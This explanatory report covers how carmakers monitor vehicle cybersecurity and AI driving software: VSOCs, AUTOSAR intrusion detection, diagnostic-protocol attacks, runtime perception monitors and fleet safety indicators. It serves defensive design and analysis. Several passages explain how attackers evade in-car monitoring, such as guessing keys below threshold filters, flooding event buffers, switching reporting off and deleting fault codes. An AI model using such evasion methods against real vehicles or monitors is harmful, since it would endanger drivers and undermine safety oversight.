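Whoever runs the VSOC, it needs a close link to the company's IT security centre, because an attacker can move between the company's IT systems and its vehicles. For example, a stolen employee password might give someone access to the server that sends out updates. The IT analysts would see an odd login and the vehicle analysts would see an unscheduled update, but neither would be conclusive alone. *CyberOps* (2022), a paper on security operations in general, argues that a centre is most effective when it serves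 the whole organisation, and that isolated centres lose sight of organisation-wide risks. A carmaker can get much of that benefit without merging the teams if each can search the other's logs and both work on the same case file.

Li Auto has partly combined its security monitoring. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* says the company has extended intrusion detection from its office systems to its factories so that it can monitor threats across both. The report describes vehicle monitoring separately.

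### What carmakers disclose about monitoring AI

XPENG, a Chinese maker of electric cars, gives one of the fuller accounts of AI monitoring. In an April press release, XPENG (2026) said it was outlining its approach to AI governance for the first time. Its *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes an AI security and compliance system that covers a model from development to retirement. An Information Security and Data Compliance Committee, chaired by the company's vice chairman, makes the main decisions. Two working groups, one for information security and one for data compliance, handle daily supervision.

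XPENG requires every AI model and outside AI service to pass an approval process. Before launch, the company tests how well a model works and how secure it is, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it fail. XPENG says that after launch "a 24/7 monitoring system is in place", with log retention and an emergency response.

This outline is reasonable but would be hard to check. The passage names no VSOC, and it does not list the signals XPENG monitors, the thresholds that trigger a response or the number of incidents. Monitoring around the clock could mean a program that tests every minute whether a chatbot's server is responding, or a team that studies every case of unexplained braking. The same paragraph covers registering algorithms and labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that the passage may be mainly about chatbots and similar services. XPENG also uploads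 camera footage from outside the car to analyse safety events, with faces and number plates obscured, but does not say there who examines it.

At XPENG, the committee and working groups that supervise AI are also responsible, on paper, for information security, including emergencies. The one drill XPENG describes for 2025 rehearsed a leak of personal data.

Geely Automobile describes its security centre in more detail. Analysts monitor a single company-wide platform around the clock, and the company says it responds to incidents on the same day. It held nine attack-and-defence drills in 2025, and its simulated attacks included vehicle systems. In describing the centre, Geely does not say whether analysts also monitor customers' cars on the road. It also reports no information-security vulnerabilities or other cybersecurity incidents for five years running. That is hard to believe literally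 of a company that sells about three million cars a year and runs tests to find weaknesses, so Geely probably means that it had none that met its own definition.

Geely Automobile names two kinds of tool for AI in operation, one that scans content for security problems and one that detects private data. It includes these tools in its response to attacks on driver assistance, which it lists among its AI risks. Although the tools could catch an assistant reading out someone's phone number, they would not detect a car braking for a bridge shadow. Geely's information-security department assesses uses of AI and investigates incidents, while quality problems go through a separate series of monthly meetings that can lead up to the board.

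Geely (2025) announced certification under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, and described training its staff to apply it. In March 2026 its driver-assistance system gained approval under UN Regulation 171. Geely must therefore have satisfied an authority that it can monitor that system after sale, but it does not explain how in its description of AI monitoring tools.

Li Auto says it continuously monitors production vehicles and those in development for security problems, and it has a Security Emergency Response Center for reports from outsiders. It has written ten emergency plans, and the three it names cover floods, earthquakes and power cuts. A Customer Safety and Quality Committee reviews product risks every month. Li Auto's clearest example of continuous monitoring is its round-the-clock battery checks. It can limit, suspend or prohibit charging in a high-risk car.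 None of these companies discloses as much about how it monitors its driving models and responds to problems with them.

The table sets out these statements. A company may do more than it publishes, and "not examined" says nothing either way.

| Carmaker | Vehicle security centre stated | AI monitoring stated | AI emergency plan stated | Security and AI monitoring connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
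| XPENG | Not named in its account of AI monitoring; holds a UN Regulation 155 certificate | Yes, 24/7; signals not given | Emergency response mentioned, without details | Same committee and working groups; no operational link described |
| Geely | Company-wide security centre, 24/7; role for cars on the road not specified | Yes, for content and private data | Emergency response mentioned, without details | Partly: information-security staff investigate AI incidents |
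| Li Auto | Continuous monitoring of production vehicles; no VSOC named in that account | Not in its account of vehicle security | Not among the three emergency plans it names | Not stated |
| Chery | Yes; it has tested an AI agent there, according to Gabriella (2025), in *Chery's Lion-AI Lab successfully deploys AI large model tech in VSOC* | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Great Wall, Seres, NIO, BYD, and European, US, Japanese and Korean makers | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

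All of these are companies' descriptions of themselves, mostly in reports for investors. The certificates are stronger evidence because an outside body carried out an assessment, but certification of a management process does not show how quickly the company would notice a faulty AI model.

Carmakers are more open about successes. XPENG says its automatic braking and steering have helped avoid more than 376,000 potential collision risks. Li Auto claims more than 10,000 major accidents avoided, and Seres Group's *2025 Environment, Social and Governance (ESG) Report* gives a figure of 2.6 million potential collisions avoided for its AITO cars. The companies count different things, so the figures cannot be compared. A company can only produce such a figure if its cars report when the system intervenes. The same records should help it find unnecessary interventions, but none of the three figures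 comes with a count of those.

### One centre, or two teams and a shared desk

A carmaker that monitors both attacks and AI failures has to decide whether one centre should handle both. The best argument for a single centre is that nobody knows the cause of an incident at first. When several cars brake hard on an empty road, an analyst who can see both the security events and the record of what the software perceived may be able to rule out an explanation within minutes. Two separate teams might each conclude that the case belongs to the other. An altered road sign, which concerns both teams, is especially easy to miss this way.

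A joint team also costs less. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five people, so two separate teams would need ten. *CyberOps* argues against fragmented centres, and its argument applies here to some extent, though the paper covers security risks rather than model errors such as misreading shadows.

One argument for separate teams is that if people who understand vehicle intrusions are scarce, people who also understand machine-learned perception must be scarcer. Another is that the work differs in urgency. An intrusion may need a response the same night, whereas the pattern that reveals a performance insufficiency may take weeks to emerge, so a night shift would not help to detect it.

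The volume of data is another difficulty. If a million cars each brake hard once a fortnight, they produce about 71,000 events a day, nearly all of them from ordinary driving. Even if software passed on only one in a thousand, analysts would receive 71 extra cases a day and could easily miss a real attack among them.

A joint centre would also create a privacy risk unless the company carefully restricted access to camera footage. Engineers who study driving failures need the footage, but most security analysts do not. VicOne cites a Reuters report that employees of a well-known electric-car company had passed around intimate recordings from customers' cars.

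Office IT offers a precedent for keeping the teams apart. Many organisations have a security centre and a separate network operations centre, according to *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), a study of software that automates security work. The security centre protects data and systems from intruders, and the network team is sometimes responsible for keeping services available. The two teams collaborate because a server that stops responding may have been attacked or may have broken.

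A carmaker could copy this arrangement and add a shared incident desk to take reports from the VSOC, field-safety engineers, customer service and any remote-operations staff. The person on duty would open a single case, make sure the cars' data was saved before newer data overwrote it, and call a specialist from each team, but would not need to diagnose the fault. Neither team could close the case until the other had checked for causes in its own area. Staffing one post at the desk around the clock takes five people, but the AI specialists could then work normal hours, with an on-call rota for emergencies.

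For a carmaker with millions of cars, the shared desk looks like the better choice, because the arguments for joining the teams mostly concern the first few hours, when the cause is unknown, and the arguments for separating them mostly concern the weeks of analysis that follow. A company with a few hundred driverless taxis already has people watching the fleet at all hours and can probably put everyone in one room. Both judgements rest on reasoning and on experience from office IT, because the carmakers' accounts above do not include response times for AI failures or how often cases went to the wrong team.

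## How security events in a car become alerts

Analysts can investigate only what the cars and servers have recorded and sent. Suppose someone plugs a device into a car's diagnostic port and tries to unlock an ECU by guessing the code. A report of the attempt has to pass through software in that ECU, a second program that sends data out of the car, and the carmaker's cloud before it reaches an analyst. Each stage discards information, mostly on purpose.

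### Recording and filtering in the car

Many ECUs run basic software that follows the specifications of AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) covers the car's own intrusion detection system (IDS), software that looks for signs of attack. The IDS consists of sensors, a manager, an event memory and a reporter.

A sensor is any piece of software that can report a security event. In the example, the sensor is the module that handles diagnostic requests. When this module rejects a wrong code, it reports an event with a number that identifies the event type. It may add the time, a count and context data, such as details of the request. Other sensors monitor the traffic on an internal network or the operating system of a single ECU. Carmakers can configure sensors to ignore event types they consider irrelevant.

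The manager runs in the ECU and decides which events to keep. For each type, the carmaker can switch reporting off, keep only the bare event, or keep the context data as well. Most events then pass through one or more filters:

- A state filter ignores events while the ECU is in a particular state, for example during start-up.
- A sampling filter passes on only some of the events of a very frequent type.
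- An aggregation filter merges repeated events into one and adds a count.
- A threshold filter passes on events only if they occur more often than a set limit within a set time.

A single wrong code may only mean that a mechanic's equipment was set up for a different model, so it makes sense for a threshold filter to drop it. But the filter also drops the attempts of an attacker who guesses slowly enough to stay under the threshold. Aggregation keeps the number of attempts but loses the details of each one.

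Other losses happen because an ECU has little memory. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) allows for an overloaded system dropping some events. When the buffers are full, the manager discards either the newest event or the least severe one, depending on the configuration. Discarding the newest is risky because an attacker could fill the buffers with harmless events before doing anything serious. If the manager has room for an event but not its context data, it processes the event without that data. It reserves separate space for reports about its own overload, so the VSOC can still learn that something is missing.

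Context data can be at most 1,500 bytes, about 250 words of plain text, because longer reports could overload the car's internal network. Timestamps can also be slightly wrong, so if two ECUs report events at almost the same moment, an analyst may not be able to tell which came first. This makes it harder to work out how an intruder moved through the car.

The manager cannot determine whether anyone has compromised the car. It handles context data without interpreting them, and AUTOSAR leaves this to others, such as a security centre. AUTOSAR also notes that security events can occur in normal operation.

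The ECU stores an event that passes the filters in its event memory, sends it to the reporter, or does both. The event memory is separate from the memory for ordinary fault codes, so the carmaker can restrict who reads it. It also preserves events while the car has no mobile signal. The reporter collects events from all the ECUs, in a message format defined in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025). It should then add information such as the car's position, and can forward everything to the VSOC. AUTOSAR does not specify the reporter itself, so each carmaker has to decide how long the reporter should hold events when the car is offline and which to delete first.

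### Why cars do not send everything

A rough calculation shows why carmakers accept these losses. A CAN bus that runs at 500 kilobits per second and is half full carries about 110 megabytes of messages an hour. A car with five of them would produce about 560 megabytes. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day and uploaded all their messages, the carmaker would receive 560 terabytes a day, not counting camera images. If each car instead sent 20 events a day with the full 1,500 bytes of context, the total would be 30 gigabytes a day.

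The carmaker can also collect more detail once it suspects a problem, because diagnostic routines can change the reporting mode of AUTOSAR's manager while the car is in use. This helps only with later events, since the manager has already discarded the earlier detail. The setting needs protection, because an intruder with the same diagnostic access could switch reporting off.

### An example: misuse of the diagnostic protocol

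Yekta and colleagues apply this kind of monitoring to Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS), the most widely used protocol for vehicle diagnostics. A workshop's computer requests a service by number, and the ECU either performs it or returns a code giving the reason for refusal. The services include reading fault codes, restarting an ECU, running a test routine and installing software. Some services require the computer to unlock the ECU first. The ECU sends a number called a seed, and the computer must reply with the matching key.

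These services give whoever uses them a great deal of control over an ECU, which makes them attractive to attackers. The paper uses a catalogue of 53 attack techniques, including guessing keys, reading out stored secrets, deleting fault codes to hide traces, installing altered software and flooding an ECU with requests. It recommends that the car create a log entry in three situations:

- An ECU receives an invalid request, perhaps because the sender lacks authorisation or because the car is travelling at high speed.
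- An ECU carries out a critical function, such as changing its memory. This can expose an intruder who has obtained a valid key and whose requests the ECU therefore accepts.
- A message does not fit the expected flow. For example, it comes from an unexpected source, or someone repeatedly asks for a seed and never sends a key.

Log entries for invalid requests and critical functions should contain the service number, details such as the data item or memory address involved, and the reason for any refusal. The researchers advise against sending the raw messages, which can be several hundred bytes long, because they could exhaust a small ECU and might reveal confidential data on the way to the VSOC. When someone installs software, the car should instead record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if the file changes.

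Many of these entries also appear during an ordinary workshop visit, so the carmaker needs further rules to pick out attacks. The car can apply some of these rules itself. For example, several failed attempts to unlock an ECU in a short time suggest that someone is guessing keys. AUTOSAR already defines a standard event for a failed attempt, so the car only needs to count these events.

Most of the techniques require information that a single car does not have. A car can log that someone opened a privileged diagnostic session, but only the carmaker's records show whether the car had a service appointment that day. After a software installation, the cloud can compare the new software's hash with those of all authorised releases, a list that an individual car cannot keep up to date. This comparison can also catch an attacker who installs a genuine but old version to exploit a known flaw.

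Attackers can do some of their preparation away from any customer's car. For example, someone who buys a used ECU and extracts its software on a workbench triggers no sensor in the fleet. The VSOC can find out only from outside reports, such as a forum post, a research paper or a supplier's warning, which it then has to match to the affected models. None of these methods detects eavesdropping, because a device that only listens makes no request for an ECU to log.

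Yekta and colleagues found that AUTOSAR's 2024 specifications had standard events for 13 of 26 UDS services, enough to log 20 of the 53 techniques fully and another 10 partly. The specifications had no event for reading stored data by its identifier, which could expose cryptographic keys, and the events for installing software did not include a hash. Coverage may have changed since then. AUTOSAR's *Technical Report on Security Events Specification* (2025) has sections on UDS, software updates, access management and secure boot (a check of the software's authenticity when an ECU starts).

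Three of the paper's five authors work for ETAS, which sells vehicle security software, but they acknowledge the gaps in their evidence. They matched techniques to detection methods only in theory and left experiments with real vehicles for later. They therefore identify the data a VSOC would need, but do not measure how many attacks it would catch or how many false alerts it would handle.

### The shift towards apps and cloud services

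An attacker who can get into a carmaker's servers may not need the car's diagnostic port. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported from January 2022 to September 2024, mainly using records from the US National Vulnerability Database. They sorted the vulnerabilities by the type of software affected. External applications accounted for 36.2%, chips and embedded software for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*.

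The researchers also compared their results with earlier work covering 2010 to 2019. Basu says in gHale (2026), *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. Some flaws were very basic, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

In December 2024 it emerged that a leak at Volkswagen had left data from about 800,000 electric cars, including precise locations and owners' contact details, openly accessible on the internet for months. The weakness was in the cloud service that received data from the cars. Ethical hackers found it after a tip from a whistleblower, gHale reports. Sensors in the cars could not have detected the leak, because the cars were sending the right data to the right place. Only the cloud service's logs could have shown that a stranger was downloading the data.

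The study therefore supports adding sensors to the cloud to record logins, large downloads and every command that a server sends to a car. It gives much weaker support for removing sensors from cars. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that reported flaws reflect where people have looked. Websites are easier for outsiders to examine than brake controllers. About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, but attackers have not necessarily used them. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

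Other counts from the same research group make the car itself look more important. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) cites a finding that nearly 67% of automotive software flaws reported over eight years related to systems on a chip, which combine a processor with other functions. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) counts 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024, four times as many as the newer study. These figures do not disprove the shift, because the periods and categories differ, but they are a good reason not to base a monitoring budget on one percentage.

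A VSOC with data from both the car and the server can also look for mismatches. If a car logs that it received an unlock command but the server has no record of sending one, somebody may have bypassed the server's normal controls.

Similarly, a VSOC can act on an outside report of a flaw in a software library only if the carmaker knows which of its cars contain that library. Libraries are ready-made code that developers reuse. Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects related to cars and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Some of the projects shared libraries, so one flaw can affect several products.

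### Why most alerts are false

Attacks on any particular car are rare, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. The figures here are illustrative:

1. A million cars each run 20 checks a day, which makes 20 million checks.
2. If 1 check in 100,000 wrongly reports an attack, the VSOC receives 200 false alerts a day.
3. If there are two real attacks a day and the checks catch 90% of them, the VSOC receives an average of 1.8 real alerts.
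4. The share of alerts that are real is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 200), or about 0.9%.

Analysts would have to examine about 112 alerts to find each real one. Detecting every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 110, to 9 in 100 million.

Requiring a second piece of evidence is easier. Suppose the cloud raises an alert only if the owner's app account also had a login from an unfamiliar phone around the same time, and that such a login happens by chance for 1 car in 1,000. False alerts fall from 200 to 0.2 a day. If half of all attacks involve such a login, the VSOC receives 0.9 real alerts a day, and 82% of its alerts are real. However, it misses more than half of the attacks.

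Comparing cars with one another has a similar effect for attacks that hit many cars at once. Suppose that each car's 20 checks are of different kinds, and that the VSOC raises an alert only when at least five cars fail the same check within the same hour. If false alarms occur at random and evenly through the day, each kind of check produces ten false alarms a day across the fleet, or about 0.4 an hour. Across all 20 kinds, five false alarms of the same kind would occur within the same hour about once every four weeks. An attack on 50 cars within an hour would almost certainly trigger an alert, even if one car in ten failed to detect it. With one such attack a day, about 97% of alerts would be real.

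This rule would find large attacks quickly, but it would never catch an attack on a single car, such as the attempt to guess a key through the diagnostic port. A VSOC therefore also needs rules that combine different evidence about the same car.

False alarms in real fleets are also often far from random. A software update can cause 10,000 cars to fail the same check in one night, which looks much like a fleet-wide attack. The VSOC's software should therefore check the update schedule and workshop records before treating a cluster of events as suspicious.

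### What laboratory results can predict

Few companies publish error rates for in-car detection. PlaxidityX, which sells automotive security software, publishes them for an AI model it has built to run in the car and sort events by type of attack. PlaxidityX's *AI-Powered Automotive Threat Detection*, from January 2026, gives an accuracy of 92%. Averaged over the model's five categories, precision (the share of the model's answers for a category that were correct) was 91%, and recall (the share of true cases it found) was 90%.

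PlaxidityX produced the data with its own testing tool, which simulated attacks such as suspicious UDS commands. It then removed traces of the test procedure that might have misled the model. It kept the validation data separate from the training data, which is good practice, but both came from simulated attacks. Real attackers may behave differently, and data from customers' cars is not cleaned first. The company also expects the model to recognise new kinds of attack by their similarity to known ones, but gives no error rate for this.

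The precision figure would not apply to a fleet even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, because precision depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 9% of harmless cases would have a precision of 91% in a test where half of the cases are attacks. If it ran all 20 million daily checks in the example above, it would produce 1.8 million false alerts and 1.8 real ones, so about one alert in a million would be real. PlaxidityX's model works on events that other detectors have already picked out, so its precision should be much higher, but the published figures do not show how much higher.

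Academic detectors often score above 99% on public recordings of CAN traffic. These recordings typically come from one or a few cars, and researchers have inserted many attacks into them, so the same problem applies.

A more useful test is to run a detector silently in ordinary cars and count its alerts, nearly all of which will be false. This takes many cars, because at a rate of 1 false positive in 100,000 checks, 100 test cars running 20 checks a day each would produce only one false alert every 50 days. Yekta and colleagues suggest tuning the rules on logs from test vehicles, which should remove frequent false alarms. Rare ones will mostly appear after sale, and at the same rate a million cars would produce 200 a day. Carmakers generally do not publish false-alarm rates from customers' cars, so outsiders cannot tell how closely laboratory results match real use.

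### What the events can reveal about AI

An AI model in a car is a file that runs on an ECU, so the same methods can detect some kinds of tampering with it. The table shows how they apply to AI.

| Change | Event that could reveal it | Other explanation, or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model file | Failed secure-boot or hash check | A memory fault can have the same effect; the check must include the model file |
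| Someone installs an unapproved or outdated model | Software-update event, with a hash that the cloud compares with approved releases | A workshop may have installed the wrong version by mistake |
| Someone changes a setting, such as a camera's calibration | UDS event for writing data | A mechanic may have recalibrated the camera after replacing the windscreen |
| The processor load is unusual | An event type that the carmaker defines itself | A busy street may give the software more objects to track |
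| Someone corrupts the model before the carmaker approves it | None in the car; perhaps an odd login to the development systems | The hash matches, because the carmaker released the corrupted file |

A matching hash therefore shows that the car is running the file the carmaker released, not that the model works well. A car that brakes for a bridge's shadow can pass all of these checks without sending the VSOC a security event.

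The lack of an event still helps a little in finding the cause. If the hash and settings are correct and the car reports no overload that might have caused it to lose some events, tampering with the model is less likely. A damaged sensor, forged input and a performance insufficiency remain possible.

A carmaker could also use the event system to report the braking itself, because AUTOSAR allows application software to define its own event types. The driving software might create an event whenever it brakes hard without a collision warning from a second sensor. The carmaker would then know when and where the car braked. But 1,500 bytes of context data are too few to hold the camera images that engineers would need to see what the software had mistaken for an obstacle.

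## Signals that driving software is failing

Security events can show that someone has tampered with driving software, but not that intact software has misread the road. Runtime monitors, which check an AI model's inputs, outputs or confidence while the car is driving, provide some evidence of misreading. Other failures show up only when the carmaker compares many cars over millions of kilometres.

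### Checks inside the car

*Model confidence.* Many perception models calculate a number for each class an object might belong to, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and convert these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the number for class i and pᵢ is its score. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest score falls below a threshold such as 0.5.

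However, models can be confidently wrong, and a model that misses an object completely gives no confidence score for it. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found in *TRIM* that low confidence predicted missed objects worse than chance. They think this is because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one high score more likely.

*Unfamiliar inputs.* Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from the training data. One method represents each image as a list of numbers, z, and calculates its distance from zₖ, the list for the k-th closest training image, as d = ‖z − zₖ‖. Another uses a network to compress and rebuild each image, then measures the error ‖x − x′‖² between the original, x, and the rebuilt version, x′. This error is usually larger for unfamiliar scenes.

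In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. A person lay down in the car's path, a position missing from the perception model's training data. The monitor flagged the scene, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording. After the researchers retrained the model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The second test used much the same scene as the retraining, so it does not show how the model would handle other people in other positions.

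An alarm for unfamiliar images is an imperfect sign of danger. A bus with an unusual advertisement may trigger it even though the software handles the bus correctly. The software may also misread a faded road sign that triggers no alarm because it resembles thousands of training images. Some changes, such as a slow increase in electric scooters, are too gradual to show in any single image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends looking for shifts in the data as a whole as well as for unusual individual images.

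Disagreement between two sensors, or two models, can indicate that at least one of them is wrong. The monitor matches the objects in their outputs and raises an alarm if, for example, the two distances to an object differ by more than a set limit. In another test, Aslam and colleagues put a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified it as a truck, but the lidar (laser scanner) model did not recognise a vehicle, so the test car stopped. With only two models, the monitor cannot determine which one is wrong.

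*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a simplified version of the design behind BMW's level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. Camera, radar and lidar channels each check for obstacles, and the car decides by majority vote, making an emergency stop if at least two channels request it. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%.

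But misses are not always independent. According to the same work, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. If a shared weakness made both miss one obstacle in 1,000, the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to about 0.13%. Even if the camera detected the obstacle in those cases, the voting rule would discard its request.

Driving software may be failing if its outputs are physically impossible. For example, if a pedestrian's estimated position jumps 4 metres between two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, the implied speed is 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h. A monitor can calculate this speed, |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| / Δt, for each object and raise an alarm if it exceeds the limit set for that type of object. It can use similar rules to detect objects that suddenly disappear.

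Rules can also check the car's plan. The BMW framework calculates the safe distance to a stationary obstacle as d = v²/(2a) + vt + m, where v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, t the reaction time and m a safety margin. At 100 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 1 metre, the safe distance is about 70 metres.

These rules need little computing power and are easy to explain, but they miss errors that are physically plausible, such as a false detection of a lorry standing still under a bridge. The distance rule also relies on the perception software for the obstacle's position, so it cannot help if the software has missed the obstacle.

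One signal is that the car has left its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather its driving system was designed for. A monitor compares the car's location, speed and surroundings with permitted values and raises an alarm if any is out of range. This check fails when the map is out of date or the car cannot measure a condition, such as a thin layer of ice.

A complete system also needs to check the flow of data and how long the model takes, because even a correct detection can arrive too late. Some companies combine many such checks. The robotaxi developer Zoox has a "robot monitor" that tracks the vehicle's overall health, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

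### How well runtime monitors work

Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that predicts when a lidar detector has missed something. It summarises the activity inside the detector over four successive scans and passes the summary to a small neural network. They tested it on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes. In 918 of these, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car.

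The best version flagged 66% of the scans in which the detector had missed something, but also 37% of those in which it had missed nothing. When set to flag 95% of the misses, it raised false alarms in 76% of the other scans. The data contain two labelled scans per second, so even the 37% rate means about 38 false alarms a minute. The researchers present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

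The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model used as a reference. It converts both sets of features into lists of numbers, a and b, and measures the angle θ between them, where cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A large angle suggests that the detector has missed a person.

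On 2,693 everyday photographs containing people, YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. With a monitor trained on the detector's actual misses and set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted and missed the other 15.5%. Three standard measures of unfamiliarity, set to the same rate, raised the share found only to about 65%. This supports training monitors on actual misses instead of on unfamiliarity, although the monitor's lead over the standard measures shrank to between three and four percentage points in pictures with rain, snow or fog.

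A car can also detect the objects around it and still drive badly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions involving two driving models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. In about 96% of the collisions, the model had detected the other vehicle beforehand. A monitor that checks only for missed objects would have raised no alert in nearly all of these cases. The simulations used vehicles that behaved in ways meant to provoke a crash, so the proportion may differ in real crashes.

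In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) therefore combined signals from perception, prediction, planning and control to predict a collision within the next three seconds. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and set each monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their monitor flagged 47% of the dangerous moments in a motorway scenario and 76% at a junction, compared with 23% and 22% for a simple rule based on the time remaining before a collision. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their monitor flagged 18% and 54%.

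A quarter of the motorway test runs and half of the junction runs ended in a collision. Real collisions are far rarer, so nearly all of the monitor's alarms on the road would be false, for the same reason that most security alerts are. None of the three monitors is accurate enough to justify an emergency stop or a call to an analyst for every alarm. They may be more useful for choosing what to record. A change in a monitor's alarm rate across thousands of cars can also be informative, even if most individual alarms are wrong.

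### What the fleet can show

A driver who takes over may have noticed something that no monitor detected. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, or about 11 an hour. Drivers initiated 92.5% of them. People also take over to leave a motorway or overtake, so a raw count mostly measures ordinary driving. The carmaker has to pick out takeovers that involve, for instance, sharp steering or heavy braking.

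The researchers also trained models to recognise takeovers. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of them when it could use the driver's pedal and steering inputs. Without those inputs, and with recordings that ended at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2%. This suggests that drivers react to things that the car's other signals do not capture. Other systems may differ, because one configuration of driver-assistance software accounts for 96% of the switches between driver and software in the data.

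A takeover also removes evidence, because nobody can observe what the car would have done next. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that copies the scene into a traffic simulation when the safety driver takes control, and the driving software continues there. The simulated outcome is only as reliable as the simulated behaviour of the other vehicles.

Carmakers can collect several other signals without waiting for a crash:

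- *Unexplained hard braking* is braking above a set deceleration, such as 4 m/s², without a driver input or an obstacle that a second sensor confirms. If only the camera detects a real obstacle, the car will wrongly count the braking as unexplained.
- *Near misses* are often defined by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left.
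- *Requests for remote help* come from driverless cars that are stuck or unsure. Several from one junction may point to new roadworks. An overall increase may simply mean that an update has made the software more cautious.

The definition of a near miss can change the results considerably. *BADAS* (2025) trained models to predict collisions from dashcam video, labelling footage as dangerous if it fell within a set time before a collision. Extending that time from 1 second to 2 raised recall from 90% to 96% but lowered precision from 79% to 74%. A carmaker that changes its definition between software versions may therefore see a false trend.

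Crashes are the clearest evidence of harm but the rarest, and minor ones may not trigger any sensor. Operators of automated cars also track minimal-risk manoeuvres, in which a car stops because it cannot continue safely. The BMW framework gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock, analysing every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet and looking for clusters in particular places. It also says that field monitoring of Personal Pilot L3 shows the system operating within expected norms, but gives no figures.

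*Shadow comparison* tests a new model without letting it control the car. The model receives live sensor data and calculates how it would steer and brake, while a human or the existing software drives. The car can calculate the average difference in acceleration over a few seconds, D = (1/n) Σ |aₘ − a_d|, where aₘ is the model's calculated acceleration and a_d is the driver's. If D exceeds a limit, the car saves the scene. Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose this for mass-produced cars, according to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023).

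A difference between what the driver did and what the model would have done does not prove that the model is wrong, because the driver may have been distracted or both choices may have been safe. The comparison also becomes less meaningful after the first few seconds. If the driver brakes and the model would not have, the car slows down anyway, so the model's later choices are based on a situation that its own choice would not have produced.

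### Turning a count into a test

Safety performance indicators, a concept from the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products, connect these counts to the safety case. Each indicator tests one claim in that case, and a value that crosses the indicator's threshold contradicts the claim, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. The company then has to correct either the system or the safety argument.

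The examples in the table are illustrative. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, while lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator that tests it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely brakes without a reason | Unexplained hard braking per 100,000 km | Leading |
| Camera and radar seldom miss the same object | Obstacles that both detect too late, per 10,000 obstacles | Leading |
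| The system recognises when it is leaving its intended conditions | Kilometres driven outside them before the system reacts, per 10,000 km | Leading |
| Drivers respond to requests to take over | Share of requests with no response within ten seconds | Leading |
| The system injures fewer people than careful drivers do | Injury crashes per million km | Lagging |

Staying below a threshold is weaker evidence than crossing it. A low rate of unexplained braking may mean that the software works well, that the weather was good, or that the second sensor wrongly confirmed the phantom obstacles. It also provides no evidence about the other claims.

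The maker can base thresholds on the evidence it gave the approval authority. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that in-service monitoring should give an early indication when a system responds differently from the one that passed its assessment. If a car braked for a pedestrian at 45 metres in approval tests and the fleet typically brakes at 35, the maker has reason to investigate even without a near miss.

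Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, says in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) that it continuously tracks indicators for its operations, organisation, product and workplaces. Staff evaluate trends and crossed thresholds and, where appropriate, enter them in a central register of safety risks. The findings can also trigger a review of the safety case. The description includes no individual indicators or thresholds, so an outsider cannot judge how sensitive the process is.

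### Which seconds the car saves

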